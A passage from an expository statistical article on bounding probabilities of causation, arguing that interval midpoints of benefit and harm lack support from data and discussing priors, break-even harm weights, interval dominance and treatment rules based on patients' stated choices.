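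The constant is 2 in this example, far larger relative to the payoffs than in the customer example. Li and Pearl then suggest giving people who are protected or harmed twice the weight of those who are unaffected, so that the payoffs are 2, −1, −1 and −2. They give no scores for this version, but by the formula group 1's payoff lies between −0.10 and 0.50, with a midpoint of 0.20. The midpoint rule would now recommend vaccinating group 1, although its true payoff in the simulated population is exactly zero.

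The other vaccine example, in Li and Pearl's *Unit Selection with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022), doesn't use a midpoint. It extends the payoffs to three outcomes: no infection, infection without symptoms and severe illness. In the invented trial, vaccination cuts severe cases from 213 to 36 in 600, but also cuts the number who avoid infection from 329 to 52. Li and Pearl count +1 for anyone the vaccine leaves better off and −1 for anyone it leaves worse off, and find a payoff between −0.228 and −0.107. Because the whole interval is negative, they conclude from the bounds alone that the vaccine is ineffective. This conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs, which give saving one person from severe illness the same weight as giving another an infection without symptoms.

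### Simulations offered as support

Examples with two groups can't show how accurate midpoints usually are, so Li and Pearl ran a simulation in their paper on treatments and outcomes with several values. They simulated 1,000 populations with two treatments and three outcomes. In each one they bounded the share of people who would have the first outcome whichever treatment they received, which corresponds to recovering with or without treatment. The intervals were 0.228 wide on average. Li and Pearl plot 100 of the populations and describe the midpoints as "almost identified with the real value", but they report no average error.

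The program in the appendix produced the true values by drawing eight random numbers between 0 and 1, sorting them, and using the nine gaps as the shares of the nine response types. This makes every possible combination of shares equally likely, which tends to put the true value near the middle of the interval the trial allows. There is no reason to expect the shares in a real population to follow this distribution.

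The draw also makes the target easy to hit. Nine shares that add up to one average a ninth each, or 0.11, so the typical interval was about twice as wide as the typical value inside it. Someone who ignored the data and guessed 0.11 for every population would be wrong by only about 0.08 on average. (Both figures are for the populations as first drawn. The program then discards those whose trial and survey data conflict, which could change them slightly.)

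The program also draws the survey data at random, and checks them against the trial's rates but not against the response types it has already drawn. The "true" value can therefore lie outside the interval. For the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, with deaths split into two kinds to make three outcomes, the program could draw a population in which 28% are helped, none are harmed and 21% survive either way. It could then pair this population with a survey almost identical to the men's, which implies that hardly any survive either way. The recorded true value would be 0.21, but the interval would lie close to zero. The paper doesn't mention how often this happened.

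Sun, Shi and Zhao (2024), in *Bounding the probability of causality under ordinal outcomes*, made a similar comparison for a different quantity, the chance that someone who improved on a drug would not have improved without it. They generated 100 cases with three outcome levels, in which the drug worked only through a mediator. They then calculated the interval twice for each case:

| | Average width | How the midpoints compared with the truth |
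|---|---|---|
| Using the mediator | 0.28 | good estimates |
| Ignoring the mediator | 0.58 | better near 1, far off near 0 |

The interval widths explain much of this. If the true value is inside the interval, the midpoint can't be wrong by more than half the width, so the average error was at most 0.14 with the mediator and 0.29 without it. Large errors near zero are also expected, because a probability can't be negative and an interval 0.58 wide therefore has a midpoint of at least 0.29, however small the true value is. The accurate midpoints in the first row are evidence that the mediator narrows the interval, but Sun and colleagues concede that drugs with only one route to the outcome are uncommon in practice.

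Their paper has no appendix, and they state only that they generated the true values randomly. Readers can't tell whether the draw favoured the middle of the interval, as Li and Pearl's did.

### From midpoints to predicting both ends

The 2019 paper also suggested using its scores as machine learning labels, the values a model learns to predict. A model trained on midpoints would give one number for each group, without showing how wide the interval was.

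Later work took up the suggestion but used the two ends of the interval as labels. In *Unit Selection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022) returned to the phone company and used much the same method as in their study of the probability of benefit, again with 32,768 groups. They set the payoffs at 1, −1, −1 and −2 and trained one network on the lower ends of the payoff interval and another on the upper ends. The average errors were 0.57 and 0.54. No response type pays less than −2, so the payoff ranges from −2 to 1, and the errors are nearly a fifth of that range. Li, Jiang and colleagues consider the errors acceptable because they take the range to be −4 to 1. The errors are too large for choosing between groups with similar payoffs.

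Ang Li, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, has kept this approach in later work. Wang and Li trained their 2025 models on the two ends of the interval for the probability of benefit. Wang and colleagues did the same, then used the predicted intervals to make a decision without taking a midpoint.

Their case is a toxic drug that can save lives. A patient should take it if the probability of benefit is at least 0.5. The rule is to treat if the whole interval is at or above 0.5, not to treat if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise to mark the case as uncertain. Ten yes-or-no traits describe each patient, and 936 of the 1,024 possible combinations have fewer than 300 recorded patients. For one simulated patient with a rare combination, the methods gave these answers:

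| Method | Interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| True bounds | 0.223 to 0.275 | do not treat |
| Plug-in estimate from the few similar patients | 1.000 to 1.000 | treat |
| Network trained on fully described groups | 0.353 to 0.591 | uncertain |
| Network also trained on groups with some traits left open | 0.199 to 0.289 | do not treat |

The interval in the third row has a midpoint of 0.47, which would mean no treatment. That happens to be right for this patient, but the midpoint would not show that the network's interval includes values on both sides of the threshold.

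Wang and colleagues then removed one of the patient's ten traits at a time. In nine of the ten cases, the true interval stayed below 0.5. In the other case it ran from 0.324 to 0.528, so even unlimited data would not settle the decision, and the better network correctly marked it as uncertain. Using the midpoint, 0.43, would have led to a plain refusal. To choose among groups, the paper suggests looking for those whose interval has a high lower end or a low upper end, so a group ranks high only if its benefit is large throughout the interval.

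In *On the Tightness of Bounds for Probabilities of Causation*, Xie and Li give a new proof that the bounds on the probability of benefit are sharp. When a sharp interval is too wide to support a decision, they advise looking for more data or further assumptions. The methods published in 2026 by Patil and colleagues and by Deja also estimate both ends of the interval. Users of any of these methods can still average the two ends and rank people by the result.

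## Why the data give no support to the midpoint over other points

The data don't make values near the middle of the interval more likely than values near its ends, so they give no reason to prefer the midpoint as an estimate. The bounds are sharp, which means that for every value in the interval, some population would produce exactly the same trial and survey results.

### Two populations with the same data

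Here are two such populations for Dawid and Senn's drug, per 1,000 people. The probability of benefit is 0.34, the midpoint, in one and 0.30 in the other.

| Response type | Choosers, benefit 0.34 | Avoiders, benefit 0.34 | Choosers, benefit 0.30 | Avoiders, benefit 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 145 | 195 | 110 | 190 |
| Harmed | 55 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Recovers either way | 55 | 95 | 90 | 100 |
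| Recovers neither way | 445 | 5 | 480 | 10 |

Both populations match every figure from the trial and the survey, but the drug harms 60 people in one and 20 in the other.

Replacing 35 pairs of choosers and 5 pairs of avoiders turns the population with a benefit of 0.34 into the one with 0.30. In each original pair, the drug helps one person and harms the other, so one of them recovers if both take the drug, and one recovers if neither does. The same is true of the new pair, in which one person recovers with or without the drug and the other recovers in neither case. The replacement therefore changes nothing that a trial or survey could measure.

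Statisticians compare two hypotheses by how probable each makes the observed data. Every possible trial or survey result has the same probability in both of these populations, so the data support them equally, whether there are 100 patients or ten million. The same holds for any other pair of values between 0.28 and 0.40.

### Four candidate values and their assumptions

Anyone who wants a single number has to get it from an assumption. Here are four candidates for the drug:

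| Probability of benefit | Probability of harm | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0 | The drug harms no one |
| 0.34 | 0.06 | Harm is exactly half its largest possible value |
| 0.362 | 0.082 | The two potential outcomes are independent among choosers and among avoiders |
| 0.40 | 0.12 | The drug helps as many people as the data allow |

We get 0.362 by multiplying probabilities within each group and adding the results. Among choosers, 200 of 700 recover with the drug and 590 of 700 would fail to recover without it. If these two outcomes are unrelated, the drug helps 24% of choosers, or 0.169 of the whole population. The same calculation for avoiders gives 0.193.

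Independence would be reasonable if choosers differed from one another only by chance, and so did avoiders. But some patients are probably frailer than others and do worse both with and without the drug. In that case many of the people who recover on the drug would have recovered anyway, and the benefit is below 0.362. If instead the drug works best for the people who would do worst without it, the benefit is above 0.362. Independence can at least be discussed in medical terms, as can the assumption that the drug harms no one. A benefit of 0.40 requires that no chooser would recover both with and without the drug, which is hard to believe of any real disease. It is also hard to think of a biological reason for harm to be exactly half its maximum. The midpoint limits the largest possible error to 0.06, which may matter to someone who has to act on a number, but that doesn't make it more likely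 to be right.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several theories fit all the evidence equally well. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman advised scientists to choose one of them anyway, using criteria such as simplicity, though he conceded that the choice "must to some extent be arbitrary". Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, objects that Friedman never explained why scientists should choose one and never considered predicting with all of them. Manski also knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Even someone who prefers simplicity would have no reason to choose the midpoint here, because the simplest population has no one of the harmed type, which gives 0.28 rather than the midpoint.

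### Different data give a different midpoint

With the trial alone, the interval for the drug is 0.28 to 0.49 and the midpoint is 0.385. With the survey alone, the interval is 0 to 0.40 and the midpoint is 0.20. With both, the midpoint is 0.34.

New evidence should tend to bring an estimate closer to the truth, but it may move the midpoint further away. Suppose the drug helps 39% of people, which is consistent with every figure in both sources. The midpoint of the trial's interval is then wrong by 0.005. Adding a perfectly accurate survey narrows the interval, which still contains the truth, but increases the midpoint's error to 0.05.

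In Mueller and Pearl's example, the trial gives the same midpoint, 0.385, for the probability of benefit in men and women. Adding the survey data narrows that probability to 0.28 for women and 0.49 for men. These are the two ends of the trial's interval, so the midpoint is as far off as it could be for both sexes. For men, the midpoint from the survey alone is 0.29, which is also too low, so no average of the two midpoints could have reached 0.49. Such populations are unusual, but no one could have told from the trial alone that this was one of them.

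Recording a covariate also moves the midpoint. Mueller and colleagues describe an invented vaccine trial with two ancestry groups of equal size. In one group, 75% survive if vaccinated and 20% if unvaccinated. In the other, 25% survive if vaccinated and 60% if unvaccinated.

| | Interval | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, ancestry not recorded | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.30 |
| First ancestry | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.65 |
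| Second ancestry | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Everyone, averaged over ancestry | 0.275 to 0.50 | 0.3875 |

The population's survival rates are 50% if vaccinated and 40% if unvaccinated, whether or not anyone records ancestry. Dawid and Senn note that, in general, averaging the recovery rates for each kind of patient returns the overall rate. Apart from sampling error, quantities that the trial identifies don't change when researchers measure another covariate. But the midpoint rises from 0.30 to 0.3875 when they record ancestry, even with unlimited data and the same people.

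### A vaccine ranking that reverses

Mueller and colleagues' other vaccine example, with older and younger patients, shows what this can do to a ranking. Suppose a health authority has too few doses and ranks the two groups by the midpoint:

| | Older patients | Younger patients | First by midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | 20% to 57%, midpoint 38.5% | 10% to 55%, midpoint 32.5% | Older |
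| Trial and survey | 20% to 40%, midpoint 30% | 40% to 55%, midpoint 47.5% | Younger |

Mueller and colleagues don't give the survey figures behind the second row, but figures that fit are easy to construct. Suppose that of every 100 older patients, 20 are vaccinated and survive, 35 are vaccinated and die, 25 are unvaccinated and survive, and 20 are unvaccinated and die. For the younger patients, suppose the corresponding numbers are 43, 3, 42 and 12. These surveys are compatible with the trial and give exactly the intervals in the second row.

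Both rows describe the same patients. If the authority wanted each dose to help as many people as possible, ranking the groups by the trial's midpoints would have led it to vaccinate the wrong group first. The trial couldn't settle the order because its intervals overlapped, but the overlap isn't visible from the midpoints alone, 38.5 and 32.5. With the survey added, the ranking no longer depends on midpoints, because younger patients benefit at least as often as older ones at every pair of values in the two intervals.

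With different surveys, the same trial could also have given the opposite result, with bounds of 40% to 57% for the older patients and 10% to 30% for the younger ones.

### The midpoint depends on the scale

The midpoint of an interval depends on the scale used. The probability of benefit from Dawid and Senn's drug lies between 0.28 and 0.40, with a midpoint of 0.34. Mueller and Pearl's measure, one divided by that probability, is the number of patients a doctor must treat to help one. It lies between 2.5 and 3.57, and its midpoint of 3.04 corresponds to a probability of 0.329. On the odds scale, which many medical statisticians use, the midpoint corresponds to a probability of 0.345. Nothing in the data makes one scale more correct than another.

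The midpoint depends on whether benefit is expressed as a probability or as the number of people treated to help one, though the difference is small when the interval is narrow. For the younger patients in the vaccine trial, an interval of 10% to 55% means treating between 1.8 and 10 people to help one. The midpoint of that range is 5.9, which corresponds to a 17% probability of benefit, about half the usual midpoint of 32.5%. A third group with an interval of 25% to 35% would rank below the younger patients by the midpoint of benefit, 30% against 32.5%, but above them by the midpoint of the number to treat, 3.4 against 5.9, because a lower number is better. If the lower end of an interval is zero, the number to treat has no upper limit, and so no midpoint.

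A patient might also ask how many people the drug helps for each one it harms. For Dawid and Senn's drug, the data allow any ratio from 3.3 upwards, with no upper limit because harm may be zero. Dividing the midpoint for benefit by the midpoint for harm gives 5.7, but the data don't support that ratio over any other in the range.

Midpoints do stay consistent when quantities are only added, subtracted or multiplied by constants. The midpoints of benefit and harm, 0.34 and 0.06, differ by 0.28, which is the average effect. The midpoints of all four response types add up to one, so they describe a possible population, the one in the first table with a benefit of 0.34. Li and Pearl's payoff formula multiplies the probability of benefit by a constant and adds another constant, so using the midpoint probability of benefit in the formula gives the midpoint of the payoff interval.

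This consistency also means that some scores don't depend on the midpoint. In the vaccine example, the midpoint of harm from the trial alone is 18.5% for older patients and 22.5% for younger ones. After the survey, the figures are 10% and 37.5%. Benefit minus harm is 20 points for older patients and 10 for younger ones both before and after the survey, so older patients come first each time. The unidentified part cancels in the subtraction, leaving the average effect that the trial measured.

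### The uniform prior that gives the midpoint

A better defence of the midpoint comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible truths, and updates it with the data. An analyst who knows nothing about a drug might treat all possible populations as equally likely. Under one natural version of this idea, the expected probability of benefit is exactly the midpoint.

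There are eight kinds of people, as earlier, one for each combination of response type and natural choice. Suppose every way of dividing a population among them is equally likely. If there are then enough data to fix the trial's two recovery rates and the survey's four shares, only the shares of helped choosers, H₁, and helped avoiders, H₀, can still vary, as in the linear programme.

The prior gives every division the same density, so all pairs of values for H₁ and H₀ that fit are equally likely. For the drug, these are all the pairs with H₁ between 0.09 and 0.20 and H₀ between 0.19 and 0.20, so the averages of H₁ and H₀ are the midpoints of their ranges, 0.145 and 0.195. The expected probability of benefit is their sum, 0.34.

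The argument does not depend on the drug's figures. Choosers and avoiders always have separate ranges, and the ends of the interval for benefit are the sums of the corresponding ends of those ranges, so its midpoint is the sum of their midpoints. With a finite sample, the analyst averages the midpoint over the figures that are plausible given the sample.

So the midpoint is the right estimate for someone who holds this prior, but few people who know about medicine would hold it. Before any data, the prior implies that a drug on average helps a quarter of the population and harms another quarter. It gives a probability of only about 4% that a drug harms fewer than one person in twenty. A doctor choosing among drugs that have already passed early safety tests would probably expect much less harm.

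The prior also leads to strong conclusions about the drug. With unlimited data, the 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, runs from 0.287 to 0.393. It excludes 0.28, the value if the drug harms no one, although that value fits the data perfectly. The probability that the drug harms fewer than one person in a hundred comes out under 5%. These conclusions all come from the prior, since the data are equally probable under every value from 0.28 to 0.40.

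Moon and Schorfheide (2009), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that this is a general difference between the two kinds of interval. In their simplest example, a quantity lies in an interval of known length, and the prior is uniform over its position in that interval. In large samples, the posterior becomes flat across the estimated interval, so a 95% credible interval can leave out a small part of each end. A confidence interval extends beyond the estimated interval because it has to cover the true value wherever it lies, including at the ends. When the data identify a quantity, the two methods agree in large samples. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, describes credible sets for partially identified quantities as too narrow by the standard of confidence intervals. It adds that the conflict is less severe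 when the aim is to cover the whole identified interval, and lists four Bayesian proposals that do so.

### Beliefs that no data can correct

With enough data, a poor prior usually has little effect on the conclusions. Moon and Schorfheide explain why this fails here, and credit the insight to a 1974 paper by Joseph Kadane. The analyst can learn the recovery rates and survey shares from the data. Once those are known, the analyst's beliefs about benefit are the same as before, because updating multiplies the probability of each possible value by how probable that value makes the data, and all the possible values make the data equally probable.

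*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) adds that the data can still be informative indirectly, by limiting the range of possible values. In this way, the trial and survey rule out a probability of benefit below 0.28 or above 0.40, but the relative weights of the values within that range come from the prior.

In Moon and Schorfheide's worked example, two firms decide whether to enter markets. In some markets either firm could profit alone but not if both entered, and the theory doesn't determine which one enters. Moon and Schorfheide try three priors for the chance that the first firm enters these markets, centred at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose three analysts each use one of these numbers for how far along its interval the drug's benefit lies. They expect benefits of 0.304, 0.34 and 0.376 respectively, and more trial or survey data of the same kind will not bring their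 estimates closer together.

Here are those answers with some others, all for the same drug and unlimited data:

| Prior belief | Expected probability of benefit |
|---|---|
| Every division among the eight kinds is equally likely | 0.34 |
| The same, with each kind split in two by a trait nobody records | 0.343 |
| Benefit probably lies about a fifth of the way along the interval | 0.304 |
| Benefit probably lies about four fifths of the way along | 0.376 |
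| An even chance that the drug harms no one, whatever recovery rates turn up; otherwise as in the first row | 0.31 |
| An even chance that the drug harms no one, with every division among the remaining six kinds equally likely; otherwise as in the first row | 0.283 |

The second row shows that "treat everything as equally likely" is ambiguous even for someone who knows nothing. Splitting each of the eight kinds of person in two by some unrecorded trait, such as eye colour, gives sixteen kinds. Treating every division of the population among sixteen kinds as equally likely is a different prior from doing the same with eight, and it gives a different answer. The gap is small here, but the principle gives no basis for choosing which list of kinds to start from.

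In the last two rows, both analysts start with an even chance that the drug harms no one. After unlimited data, the first still thinks the chances are even, while the second is 96% sure that it harms no one. The second analyst has learned only the four survey shares and the recovery rates, which are 21% if no one takes the drug, 30% if people choose whether to take it and 49% if everyone takes it. If a drug harms no one, these figures have to satisfy certain inequalities, so the second analyst's prior spreads its probability over fewer possible sets of figures and gives each of them more. Allowing harm spreads the probability over many more sets, which makes the observed figures about 22 times less probable. Before the trial began, the second analyst was therefore already committed to being 96% sure of no harm if the figures came out this way, and the first to staying at 50%.

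*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* studies mixtures of this kind, in which an analyst gives some probability to a restriction being exactly true. In the cases it covers, that probability converges to a value strictly between zero and one as the data grow, so no amount of data can fully confirm or refute the restriction. The drug would be an exception if its figures were like those for Mueller and Pearl's men, which rule out the possibility that the drug harms no one.

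A prior can still be worth using when there are good reasons for it. A pharmacologist who knows which enzyme breaks down a drug, and roughly how many patients lack it, might reasonably expect about 2% of patients to be harmed. The estimate of benefit would then be 0.30. But the support for 0.30 over 0.34 would come from knowledge of the enzyme rather than from the data, and readers would need to know that. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) recommends reporting the estimated interval, and information about the prior within it, alongside any credible set.

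Li and Pearl drew the shares of the response types uniformly in their simulation, which built in a uniform prior. If they had drawn populations in which treatments rarely harm anyone, the true probability of benefit would have been close to the lower end of its interval, and the midpoint would have been too high almost every time.

Bayesian analysts don't have to choose a prior for quantities that the data can't identify. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts a flexible prior only on the probabilities that the data identify. The method draws many plausible sets of these probabilities and calculates the interval that each set implies. The result is a distribution over intervals, which reflects sampling error but gives no value inside an interval more weight than another. Many empty intervals are a sign that the model's assumptions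 are wrong. With a large trial and survey of Dawid and Senn's drug, the same approach would give intervals clustered around 0.28 to 0.40 and no reason to prefer the midpoint, 0.34, to other values in that range.

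## Decisions that are the same across the whole interval

Often the best decision is the same at every value in the interval for the probability of benefit, so no single estimate is needed. This happens when the value at which the best decision changes lies outside the interval, and narrowing the interval then wouldn't change the decision. If that value lies inside the interval, picking a single estimate such as the midpoint determines the decision.

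### Break-even harm weights

Suppose a doctor thinks that harming one patient is as bad as failing to help several others. The harm weight is the number of people helped who would balance one person harmed, and treatment is worthwhile when benefit exceeds the harm weight times harm. Dawid and Senn suggest that a doctor who takes "first, do no harm" seriously might use a weight of 3. For their drug, benefit is always 0.28 more than harm, so the score for treating is

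benefit − 3 × harm = 0.28 − 2 × harm

The score is positive if the drug harms fewer than 14% of people. The trial and the survey together put an upper bound of 12% on the share harmed, so treatment is worthwhile at every value in the interval. The trial alone gives an upper bound of 21%, which doesn't settle whether treatment is worthwhile.

The same calculation can run in the other direction, to find how heavy the harm weight must be before treatment stops being worthwhile. This break-even weight is benefit divided by harm:

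| Possible population | Benefit | Harm | Break-even weight | Score at weight 3 | Score at weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one harmed | 0.28 | 0 | no limit | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Midpoint | 0.34 | 0.06 | 5.67 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Independent outcomes | 0.362 | 0.082 | 4.42 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| Most harm, trial and survey | 0.40 | 0.12 | 3.33 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| Most harm, trial alone | 0.49 | 0.21 | 2.33 | −0.14 | −0.56 |

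The break-even weight is lowest where harm is greatest, so only the top of the interval matters. With both sources, a doctor whose weight is below 3.33 should treat. With the trial alone, the limit is 2.33, the ratio of the two recovery rates, 49% and 21%. The trial's limit equals this ratio when the two rates add up to less than 100%, and the ratio of the two failure rates when they add up to more.

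At a weight of 5, the best choice changes when harm reaches 7%, which is inside the interval. Treatment is the better choice at the midpoint, where harm is 6%, but not if the outcomes are assumed to be independent, which gives 8.2%. No amount of similar data could show which estimate is right. Asking a pharmacologist whether the drug could plausibly harm more than 7% of people would be more useful, since a confident "no" would justify treatment without an exact figure.

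The drug cannot be ruled out from these data at any harm weight, because it may harm no one. Data can settle the decision against a drug with a positive average effect only if the lower end of the interval for harm is above zero. This is true of the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, for whom the probability of benefit is exactly 0.49 and that of harm exactly 0.21. Their break-even weight is 2.33, so a doctor who counts harm three times as much as benefit would not treat a man whose own preference is unknown.

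Dawid and Senn warn that weighing benefit against harm can lead to the opposite decision from maximising recoveries, and that taking midpoints would not prevent this. A weight of 3 does reverse the decision for the men, but not for Dawid and Senn's own drug, where every value in the interval favours treatment, as the average effect does. Weighing benefit against harm could change the decision about that drug only at weights above 3.33, and a doctor using the midpoint would decide differently only at weights above 5.67.

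Treatment may also have a cost, such as money or discomfort. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, give the value of treating a group, compared with not treating it, as

gain × average effect − (loss − gain) × harm − cost

Here the gain is the value of helping one person and the loss is the damage from harming one. A trial can identify every term except the middle one. Suppose the gain is 1 and treating a hundred people costs as much as helping five is worth. The cost is then 0.05 per person, and the break-even weight for Dawid and Senn's drug, with both sources, falls from 3.33 to 2.92. A doctor with a weight of 3 could no longer be sure that treatment was worthwhile.

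All these figures assume unlimited data. At a weight of 3, the lowest possible score is 0.04. With 1,000 people in each trial group and 1,000 in the survey, its standard error is about 0.07. It would take about 8,000 people in each to be reasonably confident that the score is above zero.

### When the payoffs make the unknown share irrelevant

If the gain from helping someone equals the loss from harming someone, the middle term in Ben-Michael and colleagues' formula is zero and the decision depends only on the average effect. Li and Pearl give a more general condition, gain equality. It holds when the payoffs for a helped person and a harmed person have the same sum as the payoffs for someone who recovers with or without treatment and someone who recovers in neither case.

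Their example is a search engine deciding whether to recommend an advertisement. The company scores user satisfaction as 2 for someone who clicks only if it recommends the advertisement, 1 for someone who clicks either way and for whom the recommendation is a shortcut, −1 for someone who never clicks, and −2 for someone who clicks only without the recommendation. These payoffs satisfy gain equality because 2 + (−2) = 1 + (−1). In a trial, 140 of 350 users click with the recommendation and 175 of 350 click without it.

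The trial allows anywhere from none to 40% of users to be of the helped type, but the average payoff is the same throughout:

| Response type | Payoff | Fewest helped | Li and Pearl's simulated population | Most helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Clicks either way | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Never clicks | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Harmed | −2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
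| Average payoff | | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

In Li and Pearl's payoff formula, gain equality makes the constant that multiplies the probability of benefit zero, so the unknown share drops out.

These payoffs can also be written without response types. The company gains 2 for each user who clicks when it recommends the advertisement, loses 1 for each who does not, and loses another 1 for each user who would have clicked without the recommendation. Each part depends on only one potential outcome, so the trial measures its average directly. If p is the click rate with the recommendation and q is the rate without it, the average payoff is 2p − (1 − p) − q = 3p − q − 1. Here that is 1.2 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.3, so the company shouldn't recommend the advertisement.

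Li and Pearl compare this with a simple test score of 2p − q, which is 0.3 and favours the recommendation. That score leaves out the loss of 1 for each user who sees the recommendation and doesn't click. Including the loss corrects the decision and requires only the trial data.

They also apply the formula to two groups of users, with average payoffs of −0.05 and 0.05, and conclude that the company should recommend the advertisement only to the second group. But each group's trial has only 350 users with the recommendation and 350 without it, so each payoff has a standard error of about 0.08. Gain equality removes the uncertainty about response types but not the sampling error.

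Li and Pearl prove that the same formula is exact for any payoffs if the treatment harms no one. The advantage of gain equality is that a manager can check it, since it concerns only the manager's own values. The payoffs in their customer-retention example nearly satisfy it. If a customer who would have stayed anyway cost the company only the $40 discount, instead of $60, a trial would give the exact payoff.

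### Ranking groups when some intervals overlap

A clinic with too few doses for everyone has to compare intervals for several groups. It can safely rank one group above another if the first group's lower bound is higher than the second group's upper bound. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls this interval dominance. The two customer-retention groups are an example.

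If some intervals overlap, the result is a partial order, in which some pairs have a ranking and others do not. Here are three invented groups:

| Group | Probability of benefit | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.30 |

Group A certainly benefits more than group C, but group B could rank above or below either of them. The possible rankings are therefore ABC, ACB and BAC, but ranking the groups by their midpoints gives only ABC.

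A partial order can still settle some decisions. If the clinic has enough doses for two groups, group A must be one of them, because only group B could rank above it. If the clinic has enough for only one group, it can rule out group C. The general method is to find the highest lower end, here 0.50, and drop every group whose upper end is below it. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) uses this method to choose among ways of managing an invasive species.

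Comparing intervals in this way can miss a ranking if the options depend on the same unknown. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 for heads and nothing for tails, and another pays 4.10 for heads and loses 0.30 for tails. The expected payoff is between 1.12 and 2.80 for the first bet and between 0.93 and 2.78 for the second. These intervals overlap almost completely, but the first bet is better by at least 0.02 at every allowed probability. Both bets have their highest expected payoff when heads is most likely, so the second bet's best case cannot occur together with the first bet's worst case.

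Two options can be ranked by calculating an interval for the difference between them and checking whether it contains zero. For separate groups of patients, this gives the same ranking as comparing the groups' intervals, because the unknown share in one group doesn't constrain the share in another. For different ways of treating the same people, it can rank more pairs than comparing their intervals does.

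Han (2019), in *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Partial Welfare Ordering*, uses a linear programme to bound the difference between each pair of policies, then keeps every policy that is not certainly worse than another. Han applies this to disadvantaged people in the United States, some of whom get a high school diploma and some of whom later get job training. The data are enough to rank only some of the policies, but Han concludes that the best one gives the training only to people with low earnings. Han argues that even a long list of remaining policies is useful, because it shows policymakers that they need better data.

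If several options remain, there may be no single best one. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) argues that the optimal choice then depends on the criterion, such as whether to guard against the worst case or aim for the best case.

### Asking patients what they would choose

The trial and the survey together identify the average effect among choosers and among avoiders. A doctor who asks a patient which treatment he would choose can therefore use a known effect instead of the unknown probability of harm. For the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, the effect is positive among choosers and negative among avoiders, so 70% survive if each man follows his own choice, compared with 49% if all of them take the drug.

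Following the patient's choice isn't always best, as the other examples show:

| | No one treated | Everyone treated | Everyone follows their own choice | Everyone gets the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 21% | 49% | 70% | 0% |
| Women | 21% | 49% | 40% | 30% |
| Dawid and Senn's drug | 21% | 49% | 30% | 40% |

The women and the patients in Dawid and Senn's example do best if everyone takes the drug, because it raises recovery on average among both choosers and avoiders. Finding the best rule takes only the recovery rates with no one treated, with everyone treated and with everyone choosing freely. If free choice gives the highest of the three rates, patients should follow their own choice. If it gives the middle rate, the trial's recommendation is best for everyone. If it gives the lowest, patients should get the opposite of what they would choose. For example, with the same trial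 results and a free-choice recovery rate of 15%, giving everyone the opposite would raise recovery to 55%.

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, develop this into a general method. Their algorithm uses a patient's measured characteristics to determine whether the doctor should follow the standard recommendation, follow their own intention or do the opposite of what they intended. They illustrate the last case with Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century Hungarian physician. Doctors sent women to elite teaching wards when they expected complications, and Semmelweis noticed that these women died more often of childbed fever. Physicians on those wards were operating after autopsies without washing their hands, so some of the women would have been safer elsewhere.

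Stensrud and colleagues prove that the best rule using both measured characteristics and natural choice does at least as well, on average, as either the best rule using the characteristics alone or leaving people to choose. This is because a rule that takes account of the choice can also ignore it or copy it. If the measured characteristics already account for all the confounding, knowing the choice adds nothing.

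The method was tested on 13,011 deteriorating patients in 48 British hospitals. The treatment is admission to intensive care within four hours. The estimates rely on bed occupancy, which affects who gets a bed and is assumed to affect survival only in that way.

| Rule for admission | Estimated seven-day survival | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctors did | 86% | 85% to 86% |
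| Best rule using age, sex and organ-failure score | 93% | 40% to 100% |
| Same, plus the doctor's own decision | 97% | 77% to 100% |

The estimates favour including the doctor's decision, but the intervals are too wide to show that either rule would improve on what the doctors did. Stensrud and colleagues also warn against strong conclusions. To use a rule that includes the doctor's decision, a hospital would have to ask the doctor about each new patient, "would you promptly admit this patient to an ICU?"

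Asking patients about their choice also affects decisions that use a harm weight. Dawid and Senn's drug harms at most 1 in 30 avoiders and helps about 19 in 30, so treating an avoider is worthwhile at any weight below 20. Among choosers, the drug may help 20 in 70 and harm 11 in 70, which gives a break-even weight of 1.82. A doctor with a weight of 3 should treat a patient whose choice is unknown, because the large, certain gain among avoiders outweighs the possible loss among choosers. If the patient turns out to be a chooser, the decision is open again.

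If the data prove that a drug harms some people, the average effects show which group to protect. In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the trial and survey data imply a positive probability of harm exactly when those data show that the treatment worsens average outcomes among choosers or among avoiders. For the men, it worsens them among avoiders. A doctor who treats only the groups that benefit on average may still harm some patients, but the data no longer prove that anyone is harmed.

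### When stated choices differ from real ones

The men's survival rate would be 70% only if each man accurately said what he would have done. If 30% of choosers and 30% of avoiders answered wrongly, following their answers would give 49% survival, the same as treating everyone, and higher error rates would give lower survival than that.

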